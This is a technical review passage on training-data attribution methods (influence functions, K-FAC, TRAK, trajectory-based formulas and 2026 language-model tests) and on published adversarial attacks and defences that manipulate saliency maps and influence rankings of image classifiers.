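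Another approach gives the curvature a simple structure. For one example, the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of two vectors, the layer's inputs $a$ and the gradient $g$ of the loss at its outputs. (In a language model, one adds up these products over the words or word fragments in the text.) K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, averages the two parts separately:

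$$\mathbb{E}\big[(aa^\top)\otimes(gg^\top)\big] \approx \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]\otimes\mathbb{E}[gg^\top].$$

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the Hessian has a trillion entries. K-FAC's two factors have a million entries each, and inverting them separately gives the inverse of their product. K-FAC ignores any relation between the inputs and the output gradients, as well as the curvature that links one layer to another. EK-FAC partly corrects this by keeping the directions that K-FAC finds and measuring the curvature along each one in another pass through the data. Grosse, Bae and colleagues used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

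TRAK shrinks the gradients instead. In *TRAK* (2023), the procedure trains several models on random subsets of the data. For each model it multiplies every example's gradient by a random matrix, which reduces millions of numbers to a list of $k$ numbers, $\phi_i$. The curvature matrix then has only $k^2$ entries. Up to the averaging over models, the score of training example $i$ is

$$\phi_{\text{test}}^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i),$$

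where the rows of $\Phi$ are the shortened gradients and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. High scores mean helpful examples here.

The random matrix discards the part of a gradient that lies outside its $k$ directions. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) reports that this can change which example ranks as most helpful. The method picked the correct one in 68 per cent of cases with $k = 1{,}350$ and in 26 per cent with $k = 450$. Treating the model as linear, which TRAK also does, was less harmful, and the lists of top examples still overlapped by 75 to 80 per cent with the correct lists.

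Some recent methods leave out the Hessian and compare gradients directly. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) does so because estimating the inverse Hessian can be unstable. In one test, each method had to find 66 toxic examples among 10,000 training conversations. On a measure with a maximum of 1, plain gradient similarity scored 0.631, a keyword search scored 0.292, and DataInf, which estimates the inverse Hessian with little computation, scored 0.152. In a second test, on tracing facts, gradient similarity and DataInf were nearly level. A poor estimate of the inverse Hessian can evidently be worse than none, but this comparison doesn't show that a good estimate would be worse too.

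### The dispute over retraining

Koh and Liang's correlation of 0.86 with retraining came from one small convolutional network. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) tested whether it would hold for other networks, starting with a tiny one that classified iris flowers. When this network was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that makes the loss more bowl-shaped, the influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 with retraining. Without weight decay, the correlation was 0.51. Widening the network's layers from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. LiSSA could not have caused these errors, because the network was small enough for Basu and colleagues to compute and invert the exact Hessian.

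For larger image classifiers, they chose a test image, took the 40 training images with the most influence on it, and removed each in turn. To save time, after each removal they continued training from the finished model for 6 per cent of the original number of steps. The table gives the rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs.

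| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, agreement fell as the networks got deeper. Without it, the pattern on CIFAR-10 was irregular, and two of the deeper networks did better than they had with weight decay. Agreement also depended heavily on the test image. For the small CNN, which closely followed Koh and Liang's set-up, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92.

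Basu and colleagues also tested training images with unremarkable scores, which Koh and Liang had not done, and found much weaker agreement. Some of that drop is expected, because these images had similar scores and even small errors would put them in the wrong order.

On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. But retraining was itself unreliable at this scale. Training the model for two more epochs (full passes through the data) with no image removed lowered the loss on one test image by 0.679. Removing a single photograph would probably have a much smaller effect, which the extra training could easily hide.

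#### A different target for the scores

Bae and colleagues argued that influence functions in neural networks accurately estimate something other than leave-one-out retraining. They called it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters at which training stopped, and let $f(\theta, x_i)$ be the network's output on example $i$. For an extra weight $\epsilon$ on example $z$, the PBRF gives the parameters that minimise

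$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i), f(\theta^s,x_i)\big) + \epsilon L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2,$$

and removing $z$ again means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. Here $D_i$ is the Bregman divergence, the amount by which the loss at one output exceeds its tangent at another:

$$D_i(y,y^s) = \ell_i(y) - \ell_i(y^s) - \nabla\ell_i(y^s)^\top(y-y^s).$$

For the loss $\tfrac12(y-t)^2$ with label $t$, the divergence is $\tfrac12(y-y^s)^2$, which does not depend on the label. The first term of the PBRF therefore penalises changes in the model's predictions on its training data, and the last term penalises changes in its parameters. When $\epsilon$ is zero, the best parameters are $\theta^s$, no matter how early training stopped. Differentiating the best parameters with respect to $\epsilon$ at zero gives $-(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^s)$, which is the influence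 formula with both of the usual fixes.

The earlier example of estimating a mean from 1, 2 and 6 shows how far the two targets can differ. Suppose training stops at $\theta = 2$, before reaching the mean, 3. Retraining to the end without the 6 gives 1.5. The estimate falls by only 0.5 because finishing the training raises it by 1 and removing the 6 lowers it by 1.5. The PBRF leaves out the effect of finishing. With no damping, it moves the estimate from 2 to 0, while the influence function predicts 0.67. Both falls are larger than the 0.5 from retraining, and they differ from each other because the influence function follows a tangent, as before.

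Bae and colleagues divided the distance between influence scores and retraining from scratch into five parts.

| Part | Source of the difference |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining from scratch may reach a different minimum from retraining that starts at the trained parameters |
| Proximity gap | Damping keeps the parameters close to their trained values |
| Non-convergence gap | Retraining also continues training that had stopped early |
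| Linearisation error | The influence function follows the tangent of a curved response |
| Solver error | LiSSA only approximates the product with the inverse matrix |

The difference between retraining and the computed scores consists of the three gaps, which lie between retraining and the PBRF, and the two errors, which lie between the PBRF and the scores. To measure them, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random examples, one at a time, from the training data of networks for regression, image and language tasks. The gaps accounted for most of the difference in every neural network. In a small language model, the non-convergence gap was the largest. Stronger damping reduced both errors but widened the proximity gap, so making the calculation more stable can move the scores further from the results of retraining.

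For a ResNet-20 trained on MNIST, the predicted changes in test loss had a rank correlation of −0.06 with retraining from scratch, 0.09 with retraining from the trained parameters, and 0.76 with the PBRF. For AlexNet, another image classifier, the three correlations were −0.08, 0.58 and 0.99. LeNet had the lowest correlation with the PBRF, at 0.52.

These results explain much of the disagreement with retraining, but the disagreement can still cause problems. The PBRF includes the same damping and early stopping as the influence formula, so a close match is less impressive than one with an independent target. Whether the PBRF is good enough depends on the use. Bae and colleagues show that it can find mislabelled examples, a task that doesn't require knowing what full retraining would do. But a bank that wants to know which loans it would have refused without one agency's records needs the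 result of full retraining, and a score that matches the PBRF may mislead it.

The two studies also disagree about the size of the warm-start gap. Basu and colleagues found that retraining from scratch and from the trained parameters gave similar results, which would make the gap small, but Bae and colleagues found it to be one of the main parts. They also found no strong link between depth and any of the five parts.

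In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) examined the procedures used to validate influence functions, first on models that met the convexity assumption and then on deeper ones. They concluded that these procedures may have caused the apparent fragility. Basu and colleagues' trouble with ImageNet supports this conclusion, but their iris experiment is harder to explain this way. It used the exact Hessian and a small, fully trained network, yet the correlation was only 0.51 without weight decay.

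The PBRF has since become a common target for work on large models. Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, still reports that the original influence formula performs poorly in practice, and presents the PBRF as a way to avoid the formula's unrealistic assumptions.

### Tests on language models in 2026

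#### Following the training run

Some methods avoid the assumption of a minimum by following the training run step by step. Suppose example $z$ appeared at step $s$ of a run with $T$ steps, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, the size of the update at step $t$. For ordinary gradient descent, leaving $z$ out of that step should raise the test loss by about

$$\eta_s\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_T)^\top\Big[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_t H_t)\Big]\nabla L(z,\theta_s).$$

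The product carries the small change at step $s$ through all the later updates. The formula requires a record of the training run, but not an inverse or a finished run. The matching test replays the same run in the same order, leaving the example out of step $s$ only.

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors of trajectory-based methods into three kinds: a formula that does not match the actual training procedure, linear approximation, and numerical noise from the hardware. The most serious mismatch was in the optimiser. Existing formulas assumed plain gradient descent, but developers usually train with AdamW, which scales each parameter's update and carries over information from earlier steps. Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW and compared it with the existing ones by measuring how well each formula's predictions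 rank-correlated with the results of replayed training.

| Model and data | Learning rate | Gradient descent formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Simple network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
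| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The corrected formula did better in every setting, but both formulas were less accurate at higher learning rates, where each step departs further from its linear approximation. Errors also accumulate, so the effect of an example used early in a long run is harder to predict than the effect of one used near the end.

*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the AdamW study, reports a correlation of 0.845 for GPT-2 using the same formula. MAGIC, a method from another group, reached 0.833 on the same test. These correlations are high for a language model, but the test covered only 16 steps of further training (512 sequences in batches of 32). They are weak evidence of how accurate either method would be over the months of training behind a commercial model.

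#### Removing groups of sentences

Deleting one sentence from millions usually has too small an effect to measure. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) deleted 60,000 sentences at once. They trained five models of about 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia, and studied 15 grammatical phenomena, such as agreement between a verb and its subject. For each phenomenon, they used EK-FAC to rank the training sentences by their influence on the model's preference for correct over incorrect sentences. They then deleted the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not directly contain the phenomenon, and retrained from scratch.

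Removing the sentences identified as influential for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on held-out sentence pairs more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. This held for all 15 phenomena in all five models, and the extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Accuracy on a phenomenon fell by a median of 11.4 points when its own influential sentences were removed, but by a median of only 0.3 when the removed sentences had been chosen for another phenomenon.

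This is strong evidence that the top of an influence ranking can contain training data that matter, but it tests 60,000 sentences together, so many of their individual scores could be wrong. It also contrasts with the weak effects Luo and colleagues saw after deleting a similar share of their data. They were fine-tuning much larger models that had already learned from other text, so the models may have had less to learn from the deleted examples.

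#### Splitting a corpus by a property

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influential sentences contain the property that a model has learned from them. They trained one model on a full corpus and another only on the sentences without a chosen property, then kept the test questions that only the first model got right. For these questions, they could be fairly confident that the sentences with the property had caused the difference. They used GPT-2-type models trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens (words or fragments of words).

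Each question paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They ranked training sentences by how much more influence they had on the correct member of the pair, using K-FAC, plain gradient similarity and TrackStar, a method that estimates curvature from compressed gradients. The share of the top ten that contained the property varied widely:

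- For sentences such as "There are few cars", it reached 86 per cent.
- For word order in certain questions, and for words such as "anymore" that need a negation, it reached 51 per cent.
- For reflexives such as "himself", it reached 30 per cent, although a keyword search found the right sentences every time.
- For facts, such as which city is a country's capital, it reached 35 per cent in one corpus and 26 per cent in another.

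K-FAC did best on grammar, TrackStar did best on facts, and gradient similarity was the weakest overall. But a low share does not necessarily mean the scores are wrong, because many of the other sentences were related to the property. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" is related to "The boy hurt himself". Dai and colleagues found that removing such indirect evidence can cause a large loss of accuracy. The results for facts are harder to interpret. In the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent of the top ten sentences under K-FAC mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19 per cent mentioned both. Removing the supporting sentences also lowered accuracy on facts by only 3 to 4 points, so for most facts the split had not isolated what the model learned from. The study used a single training run at each data size, and influence scores can vary between runs.

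#### Comparing methods with one another

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, text similarity measured by a separate model, or shared words. For each combination of task and model, Schoenegger and Roth scored 1,000 documents and measured how well the methods' rankings agreed.

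Rankings from different kinds of method had little in common. The rank correlation was negligible between gradient methods and text similarity, and even between gradient similarity and the influence function, which start from the same gradients. The methods agreed better when comparing only two documents. One method's scores usually predicted which document another method would rank higher, though for one pair of methods the accuracy on general instruction data was only 56 per cent, barely above chance. The study did not involve retraining, so it does not establish which method is right, but it shows that the choice of method can determine which documents get the credit.

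### Accurate scores can still be manipulated

An influence score can differ from the effect measured by retraining even when nobody has manipulated the data or the model. Manipulation is a separate problem, because it changes the data or the model, and the score may be accurate for the changed version.

In the example of the twin defaulters in the bank's files, suppose one agency supplied the first record, which was worth 20 points on its own, and a second agency then submitted a copy. The copy gives the second agency half the credit under the Shapley value and reduces the first agency's leave-one-out score to zero. These scores are exact, and retraining would confirm them, so a better approximation to the Hessian would not protect the first agency.

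A manipulated estimate can therefore pass a check against retraining that would catch an inaccurate one. Estimation errors still help a manipulator, because an odd ranking attracts less suspicion when methods applied honestly disagree. A manipulator may not even need to alter anything. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could look through the available methods and report the one whose ranking supports their claim.

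## The 2017 study that altered both kinds of explanation

In 2017, Ghorbani and colleagues changed the explanations of a network's predictions by altering only the test image. They knew of no earlier adversarial attack on explanations. They presented the work that year at a NeurIPS workshop called Machine Deception and published it at the AAAI conference in 2019. Later papers often cite it for its altered saliency maps, but they also attacked influence functions, which matters for later claims to have attacked data attributions first.

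### The problem they posed

Let $I(x)$ be the explanation of a network's prediction for an image $x$. Ghorbani and colleagues looked for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\,I(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon,\;\text{with the same predicted label},$$

where $D$ measures how far the explanation has moved. The limit applies to each pixel separately, so no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, a change of size 8 is about 3 per cent of the range, and they describe such changes as imperceptible.

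The attack has to preserve only the predicted label, so the network's confidence may change. In practice, it changed little. In the experiment with influence functions, the largest targeted changes to the images altered confidence by less than 5 per cent on average. For three ImageNet pictures in the paper, the network became more confident after the attack.

A targeted attack requires control of the image before the network receives it and knowledge of the network's weights. Attacking an influence function also requires the training data, or quantities computed from them. A company that supplies diagnostic software to hospitals might have all of this, but a patient would normally have none of it. The study was mainly concerned with the person reading the explanation. A doctor might examine the highlighted region of a pathology image and then look for similar features in other patients, so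 an attacker could draw attention away from the part that matters. The study showed that manipulation was technically possible for someone with full knowledge of the system, but it did not identify anyone who would gain by it.

### Moving the saliency maps

The study tested three feature attribution methods: the input gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares the image with a reference, such as an average image. It works backwards through the network, dividing the difference in output among the neurons in proportion to how much each one's activation differs from its activation on the reference. For all three methods, Ghorbani and colleagues divided the size of each pixel's score by the total size of all the scores, so multiplying every score by the same number would not count as a change.

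The study used SqueezeNet, a small image classifier already trained on ImageNet, and 512 test images that the network classified correctly. The baseline randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by $\epsilon$. The study also introduced two targeted attacks. The top-k attack lowered the scores of the pixels that had originally ranked highest, and the centre attack moved the map's centre of mass (the average position of its pixels, weighted by score) as far as it could.

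After random noise of size 8, on average fewer than 300 of the original top 1,000 pixels remained in the top 1,000 for each of the three methods. A typical image for such networks has about 50,000 pixels, so two unrelated rankings would share only about 20 of their top 1,000. The noise therefore left part of the explanation intact but made the ranks of individual pixels unreliable. Both targeted attacks lowered the overlap and the rank correlation much further, and even changes of size 2 had a clear effect.

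Integrated gradients held up best against both noise and the targeted attacks. This may be because the method averages gradients at 100 points between the reference and the image, and a perturbation moves all but the last of these points less than it moves the image.

The overlap figure makes noise look more damaging than it is. If the highlighted patch on a butterfly's wing shifts by two pixels, the top-1,000 overlap can fall sharply even though a person would see almost the same map. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (2024) gives this as one reason random changes can look like a strong attack, and proposes measures that take the location of pixels into account. Ghorbani and colleagues had already found that the movement of the centre of mass matched their own impression of how much a map had changed better than the other two measures did. Random noise disturbed small areas but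 left the overall shape of the maps largely unchanged, whereas the centre attack moved the highlighted area. The targeted attacks are therefore much better evidence that an explanation can change in a way that would mislead someone.

### Changing which training images get the credit

The second experiment followed Koh and Liang's approach. Ghorbani and colleagues took Inception v3, froze every layer except the last, and trained that layer on 1,000 pictures of roses and sunflowers. The network classified 97.5 per cent of the validation images correctly. The influence formula used only the last layer's parameters, which made it feasible to compute the attack's gradient exactly. The approximation errors that cause trouble in deep networks are therefore unlikely to explain the results.

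The attack on influence functions needed only one gradient step. Grouping the last two factors of the influence formula gives

$$\mathcal{I}(z_i,z_{\text{test}})=-\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top s_i,\qquad s_i=H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\hat\theta).$$

The vector $s_i$ depends on the training image and the finished model, so altering the test image changes only the other factor. An attacker can compute $s_i$ once and then differentiate the score with respect to the test image's pixels. If the score were linear in the pixels, each pixel would contribute separately, and the best attack would move every one of them by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the score. The score is only approximately linear, but over such small changes the approximation was good enough. They used this step to lower the combined influence of the three training images that had ranked highest.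 (Like some later papers, they treat high scores as support for the prediction despite the minus sign.)

The frozen layers also help to explain why the prediction could stay the same. They turn a picture into a list of 2,048 features, $\phi(x)$, and the last layer is in effect a logistic regression on those features. With $q_{\text{test}}$ again standing for the probability of the wrong label, the score becomes

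$$\mathcal{I}(z_i,z_{\text{test}})=q_{\text{test}}\,y_{\text{test}}\;\phi(x)^\top s_i.$$

The factor $q_{\text{test}}\,y_{\text{test}}$ is the same for every training image, so the ranking depends only on the direction of $\phi(x)$. The prediction depends on a single weighted sum of the features, so many changes to the features would leave that sum almost the same while reordering the training images.

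The researchers tested the attack on 200 pictures. At size 8, on average only 2 of the 5 most influential training images stayed in the top 5, and the influences before and after the change were essentially uncorrelated. Still, the top of the list was more stable than the correlation alone suggests, because two unrelated rankings of 1,000 images would rarely share even one of their top five. Random noise of about size 10 had much less effect, lowering the rank correlation to 0.8 and generally leaving the most influential images in place.

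In one example, the network correctly classified a picture of a sunflower, and the three most influential training images showed sunflowers and yellow petals. After the attack, the network was more confident that the picture showed a sunflower, but the most influential images were of pink and red roses. In another example, the ranking almost completely reversed. The original and altered pictures looked identical but had different lists, and a user who saw only one list could not tell that the other existed. The list of roses is not necessarily wrong, since Koh and Liang found dogs among the most helpful images for recognising a fish.

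### Curvature and the number of pixels

To explain the fragility of feature attributions, Ghorbani and colleagues examined how the gradient changes from one input to the next. Let $S(x)$ be the network's score for the predicted class. A small change $\delta$ alters the gradient by approximately

$$\nabla_x S(x+\delta)-\nabla_x S(x)\approx \nabla_x^2 S(x)\,\delta.$$

The matrix here contains second derivatives with respect to the pixels, while the one in the influence formula contains second derivatives with respect to the parameters. For a linear model, $S=w^\top x$, the gradient is $w$ for every image, so the matrix is zero and no change to the image can alter the saliency map.

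Their simplest model with curvature has one layer, $S=g(w^\top x)$, where $g$ is a smooth curve such as the logistic function. Its gradient is $g'(w^\top x)\,w$, and the relative change in the gradient for each feature is

$$\frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}\;w^\top\delta.$$

If every pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its weight, $w^\top\delta$ equals $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. If $w$ has length 1 and $d$ entries of equal size, each entry has absolute value $1/\sqrt d$, and the total is $\epsilon\sqrt d$. This is about $2\epsilon$ for the five entries on the loan form, $55\epsilon$ for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, and nearly $390\epsilon$ for the roughly 150,000 numbers in an ImageNet image. Many changes too small to see can therefore add up to a large change in the gradient, as long as the size at which a pixel's change becomes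 visible stays the same when the image has more pixels.

The attacks had less effect on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, as this argument predicts. But the two experiments also used different networks, so the number of pixels may not be the only reason.

The one-layer model cannot fully account for the attacks, because in it every feature's score changes by the same proportion. A feature with 75 per cent of the total score keeps that share. The gradient gets larger or smaller, but the ranking stays the same, and so does the map once the scores are divided by their total. The input change that most affects the gradient also most affects the output, so, as Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge, an attacker could not alter the explanation independently of the prediction.

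A second layer makes both possible. The score is now $S=\sum_j v_j\,g(w_j^\top x)$. Its gradient is a mixture of the weight vectors $w_j$, and changing the image can alter their proportions. The researchers showed that, for perpendicular weight vectors, the gradient and the score generally change fastest in different directions.

A function of two features is enough to show the effect. Let $S=\tfrac12x_1^2+\tfrac12x_2^2$, so that the gradient is $(x_1,x_2)$. The first feature ranks higher at the input $(1.1, 1.0)$ and the second ranks higher at $(1.0, 1.1)$, although the output is 1.105 at both.

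Ghorbani and colleagues then measured the angle between the two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and made a similar measurement for influence on the 200 flower pictures. The directions were generally close to perpendicular, as two random directions in thousands of dimensions nearly always are. This is what one would expect if explanation and prediction were sensitive to unrelated changes, so an attacker can usually change one without much affecting the other.

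Image networks often use units called ReLUs, which output zero up to a threshold and rise linearly above it. In such a network the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and the gradient jumps when the input crosses a threshold. For the CIFAR-10 measurement, the researchers replaced the ReLUs with a smooth approximation and retrained the network, and its accuracy stayed at 73 per cent. The curvature formula therefore describes a smoothed network, but in a ReLU network, crossing many thresholds can change the gradient in much the same way.

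Their version of the argument for influence functions leaves out a term. In the one-layer model, the gradient with respect to the parameters is proportional to $g'(w^\top x)\,x$, which contains the input itself. The relative change in its $i$-th entry is therefore

$$\frac{\delta_i}{x_i}+\frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}\;w^\top\delta,$$

and the study gives only the second part. That part is the same for every entry, so it could not reorder the training examples. The first part can reorder them, even when $w^\top\delta=0$ and the prediction does not change at all. An influence ranking can therefore depend on small changes to the input even in linear regression, where the saliency map is constant. In the flower experiment, $\phi(x)$ takes the place of $x$, and the frozen layers can turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in the features.

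### A broken method or a fragile network

In the 2017 text, Ghorbani and colleagues described their focus as the interpretation method rather than the network. In the published version, they added that their attacks do not show the methods to be broken. A saliency map is meant to measure the network's sensitivity at one particular input, and after the attack it correctly measures the sensitivity at the altered input. The two maps differ because the network's sensitivity differs between two images that look the same, so the fragility is in the network.

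Chang and Lipson (2019), in *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research*, describe only the attack on saliency maps and warn against trusting medical results based on "fragile interpretation methods". Nielsen and colleagues instead cite later research that attributes manipulated explanations to weaknesses in the network, such as decision boundaries that are not smooth.

The two-feature function supports the distinction, since its gradient is exact at both inputs even though the ranking reverses. Similarly, if a rose has a high influence score for the altered sunflower picture, retraining the last layer with slightly more weight on that rose should change the loss on that picture by about the predicted amount. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls influence functions a principled first-order way to ask which examples support a prediction, but warns that they do not certify robustness.

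A user can therefore still draw some narrow conclusions from an image's explanations, even if someone altered the image to produce them. An input gradient shows which pixels the network's output is most sensitive to at that exact image. An influence ranking shows which training images would most change the loss on that image if they were given extra weight.

Users usually want to know something broader, such as whether the network recognises butterflies by their wings. Chang and Lipson discuss a monarch butterfly whose map moved from the wings to leaves in the background. Neither map proves that the network needed the part it highlighted. To find out, one would have to cover each part and see whether the prediction changed. Similarly, a list of influential rose images for one picture is poor evidence about how the network learned to recognise sunflowers in general.

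Checking whether random noise changes the explanation can reveal some of this fragility, but it can also make a fragile explanation look stable, as it would have in the flower experiment.

Robustness also depends on the attribution method. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) repeated the top-k attack at sizes from 2 to 16 and compared saliency maps and integrated gradients with methods that average gradients over many noisy copies of the image. On normally trained networks, the averaging methods held up better on most measures, especially on ImageNet. Unlike the other two, they measure the network's sensitivity over a small region around the image. This may suit a user who wants to know about similar images, but it may not suit someone trying to find the exact point where a network misbehaves.

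In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the weakness of an attribution method separately from that of the network. They trained one accurate and one inaccurate network on each of three image data sets, and compared eight methods. An existing measure ranked the methods differently for the accurate and inaccurate networks. On CIFAR-10, for example, it placed integrated gradients last for the accurate network and fourth for the inaccurate one. Their own measure compares explanations only between nearby images to which the network gives similar scores for the predicted class, and it ranked the methods in the same order for both networks.

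This does not fully separate the two faults. The two-feature function has the same output at both inputs, so the new measure would penalize the gradient method for the reversed ranking, even though the gradient was correct. The measure also uses the distance between scores without putting different methods on a common scale, so a method could look stable just because its scores are small.

Kiourti and colleagues also tested fidelity, which measures how well the scores predict the change in output when parts of the image are removed. SmoothGrad, an averaging method, was the second most robust but had the lowest fidelity. Integrated gradients had low robustness and higher fidelity. The researchers ask whether robustness trades off against fidelity. If it does, a stable explanation may be less informative about what the network did.

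If the fragility comes from the network, one could also train a more robust network. Ghorbani and colleagues suggested limiting the size of each layer's weights, which bounds how fast the gradient can change, though they warned that such bounds are rarely tight in practice. Others added a training penalty for changes in integrated gradients, and *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) uses networks trained this way for comparison. For data attributions, *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) offers guarantees against shifts in the data distribution, which is a different problem from an altered test image. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* reports that adversarial training, in which a network learns from deliberately altered images, made feature attributions more robust on smaller data sets but not on larger ones.

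## Feature attributions altered through the input or the model

The 2017 attacks changed an explanation without specifying what would replace it. Someone hiding a fact usually needs more control, because a scrambled explanation can raise suspicion. In 2019 researchers showed that altering either the input or the model can provide that control. Altering the model changes the explanations of all its predictions at once.

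### Giving an image a chosen map

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered images so that their explanations matched a target map. In one example, the map spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". The attacker knows the network's weights but changes only the image. Ghorbani and colleagues had required only that the predicted label stay the same, but Dombrowski and colleagues also kept the network's output for every class nearly constant, so a user who checked the confidence would not notice the manipulation either.

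They attacked six attribution methods, including the input gradient, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), on VGG-16, an image network pretrained on ImageNet. LRP starts with the score of the predicted class and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer, according to how much each contributed, until it reaches the pixels. For each method, they made 100 attempts. In each attempt, they drew two pictures at random, computed the attribution map of one, and searched for a small change to the other that would reproduce that map. In one pair, a picture of a dog received the explanation of a picture of a cat.

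Every altered picture kept its label, and the median change in the network's outputs was on the order of 0.001. The new maps closely resembled their targets for all six methods. Three other networks gave similar results.

To explain this, Dombrowski and colleagues considered all the images that receive the same score for the predicted class. These images form a surface, and the gradient at each image is at right angles to it. An altered image that keeps its score stays on the surface, so its gradient can turn only as far as the surface bends along the way. If $n$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, then for two nearby images $p$ and $p_0$ on the surface

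$$\lVert n(p)-n(p_0)\rVert \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,p_0)\;\le\;\beta\,C\,d(p,p_0).$$

Here $d$ is the shortest distance along the surface, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the surface's greatest curvature in that neighbourhood. $C$ depends on the network's weights, and $\beta$ measures how abruptly its units switch on.

The function $\tfrac12x_1^2+\tfrac12x_2^2$, whose ranking reversed between (1.1, 1.0) and (1.0, 1.1), illustrates the first inequality. Its surface of constant output through these points is a circle of radius 1.49, so its curvature is 1/1.49, or 0.67. The points are 0.141 apart along the circle, which gives a bound of 0.095. The gradient turns by almost exactly that amount, about 5.5 degrees. On a circle with a tenth of the radius, moving the same distance would turn the gradient by nearly 55 degrees.

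In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the curvature is unbounded. The second inequality therefore applies only when the smooth function softplus, $\tfrac1\beta\log(1+e^{\beta x})$, replaces each ReLU. The larger $\beta$ is, the more closely softplus approximates the ReLU.

The bound limits how far a gradient can turn, but it doesn't prove that a sharply curved network is easy to attack. The evidence for that comes from the experiments. The bound also doesn't guarantee that images that look alike have gradients pointing in similar directions, because two such images can be far apart along a folded surface. The theorem covers only the gradient method, although the experiments suggest a similar result for methods such as LRP.

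### Smoother activations and training for stability

Because a smaller $\beta$ gives a smaller bound, Dombrowski and colleagues proposed computing explanations from a copy of the network with softplus units and a $\beta$ of about 1, while the original network still makes the predictions. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when its input rises from −0.01 to 0.01. The slope of a softplus with $\beta=1$ rises only from 0.4975 to 0.5025 over the same range, so crossing zero hardly affects the gradient.

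When they lowered $\beta$ for images they had already manipulated, the original maps reappeared. SmoothGrad, which averages the explanations of many noisy copies of an image, had much the same effect, and they proved that the two methods are equivalent for a network with one layer. Smoothing the activations takes far less computation because it needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, whereas SmoothGrad needs a pass for each copy, typically 10 to 50.

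An attacker who knows about the smoothing can try to manipulate the smoothed map instead. In 100 such attempts, the maps resembled their targets less than before, even though the images were changed by at least as much. Smoothing therefore makes the attack harder but does not prevent it.

Smoothing also has a drawback, because the smoothed copy is not the network that made the prediction. For DenseNet-121, Dombrowski and colleagues found that the softplus maps no longer resembled the original network's map when $\beta$ was too small. This is the trade-off between robustness and fidelity that Kiourti and colleagues suspected.

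Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, doubted that smoothing was enough, because earlier attacks had succeeded on networks with softplus units. Attackers choose a large $\beta$ to make their softplus network behave like the original, and this leaves most of the curvature in place. The defence uses a small $\beta$, which reduces the curvature, so those attacks are weaker evidence against it than they seem.

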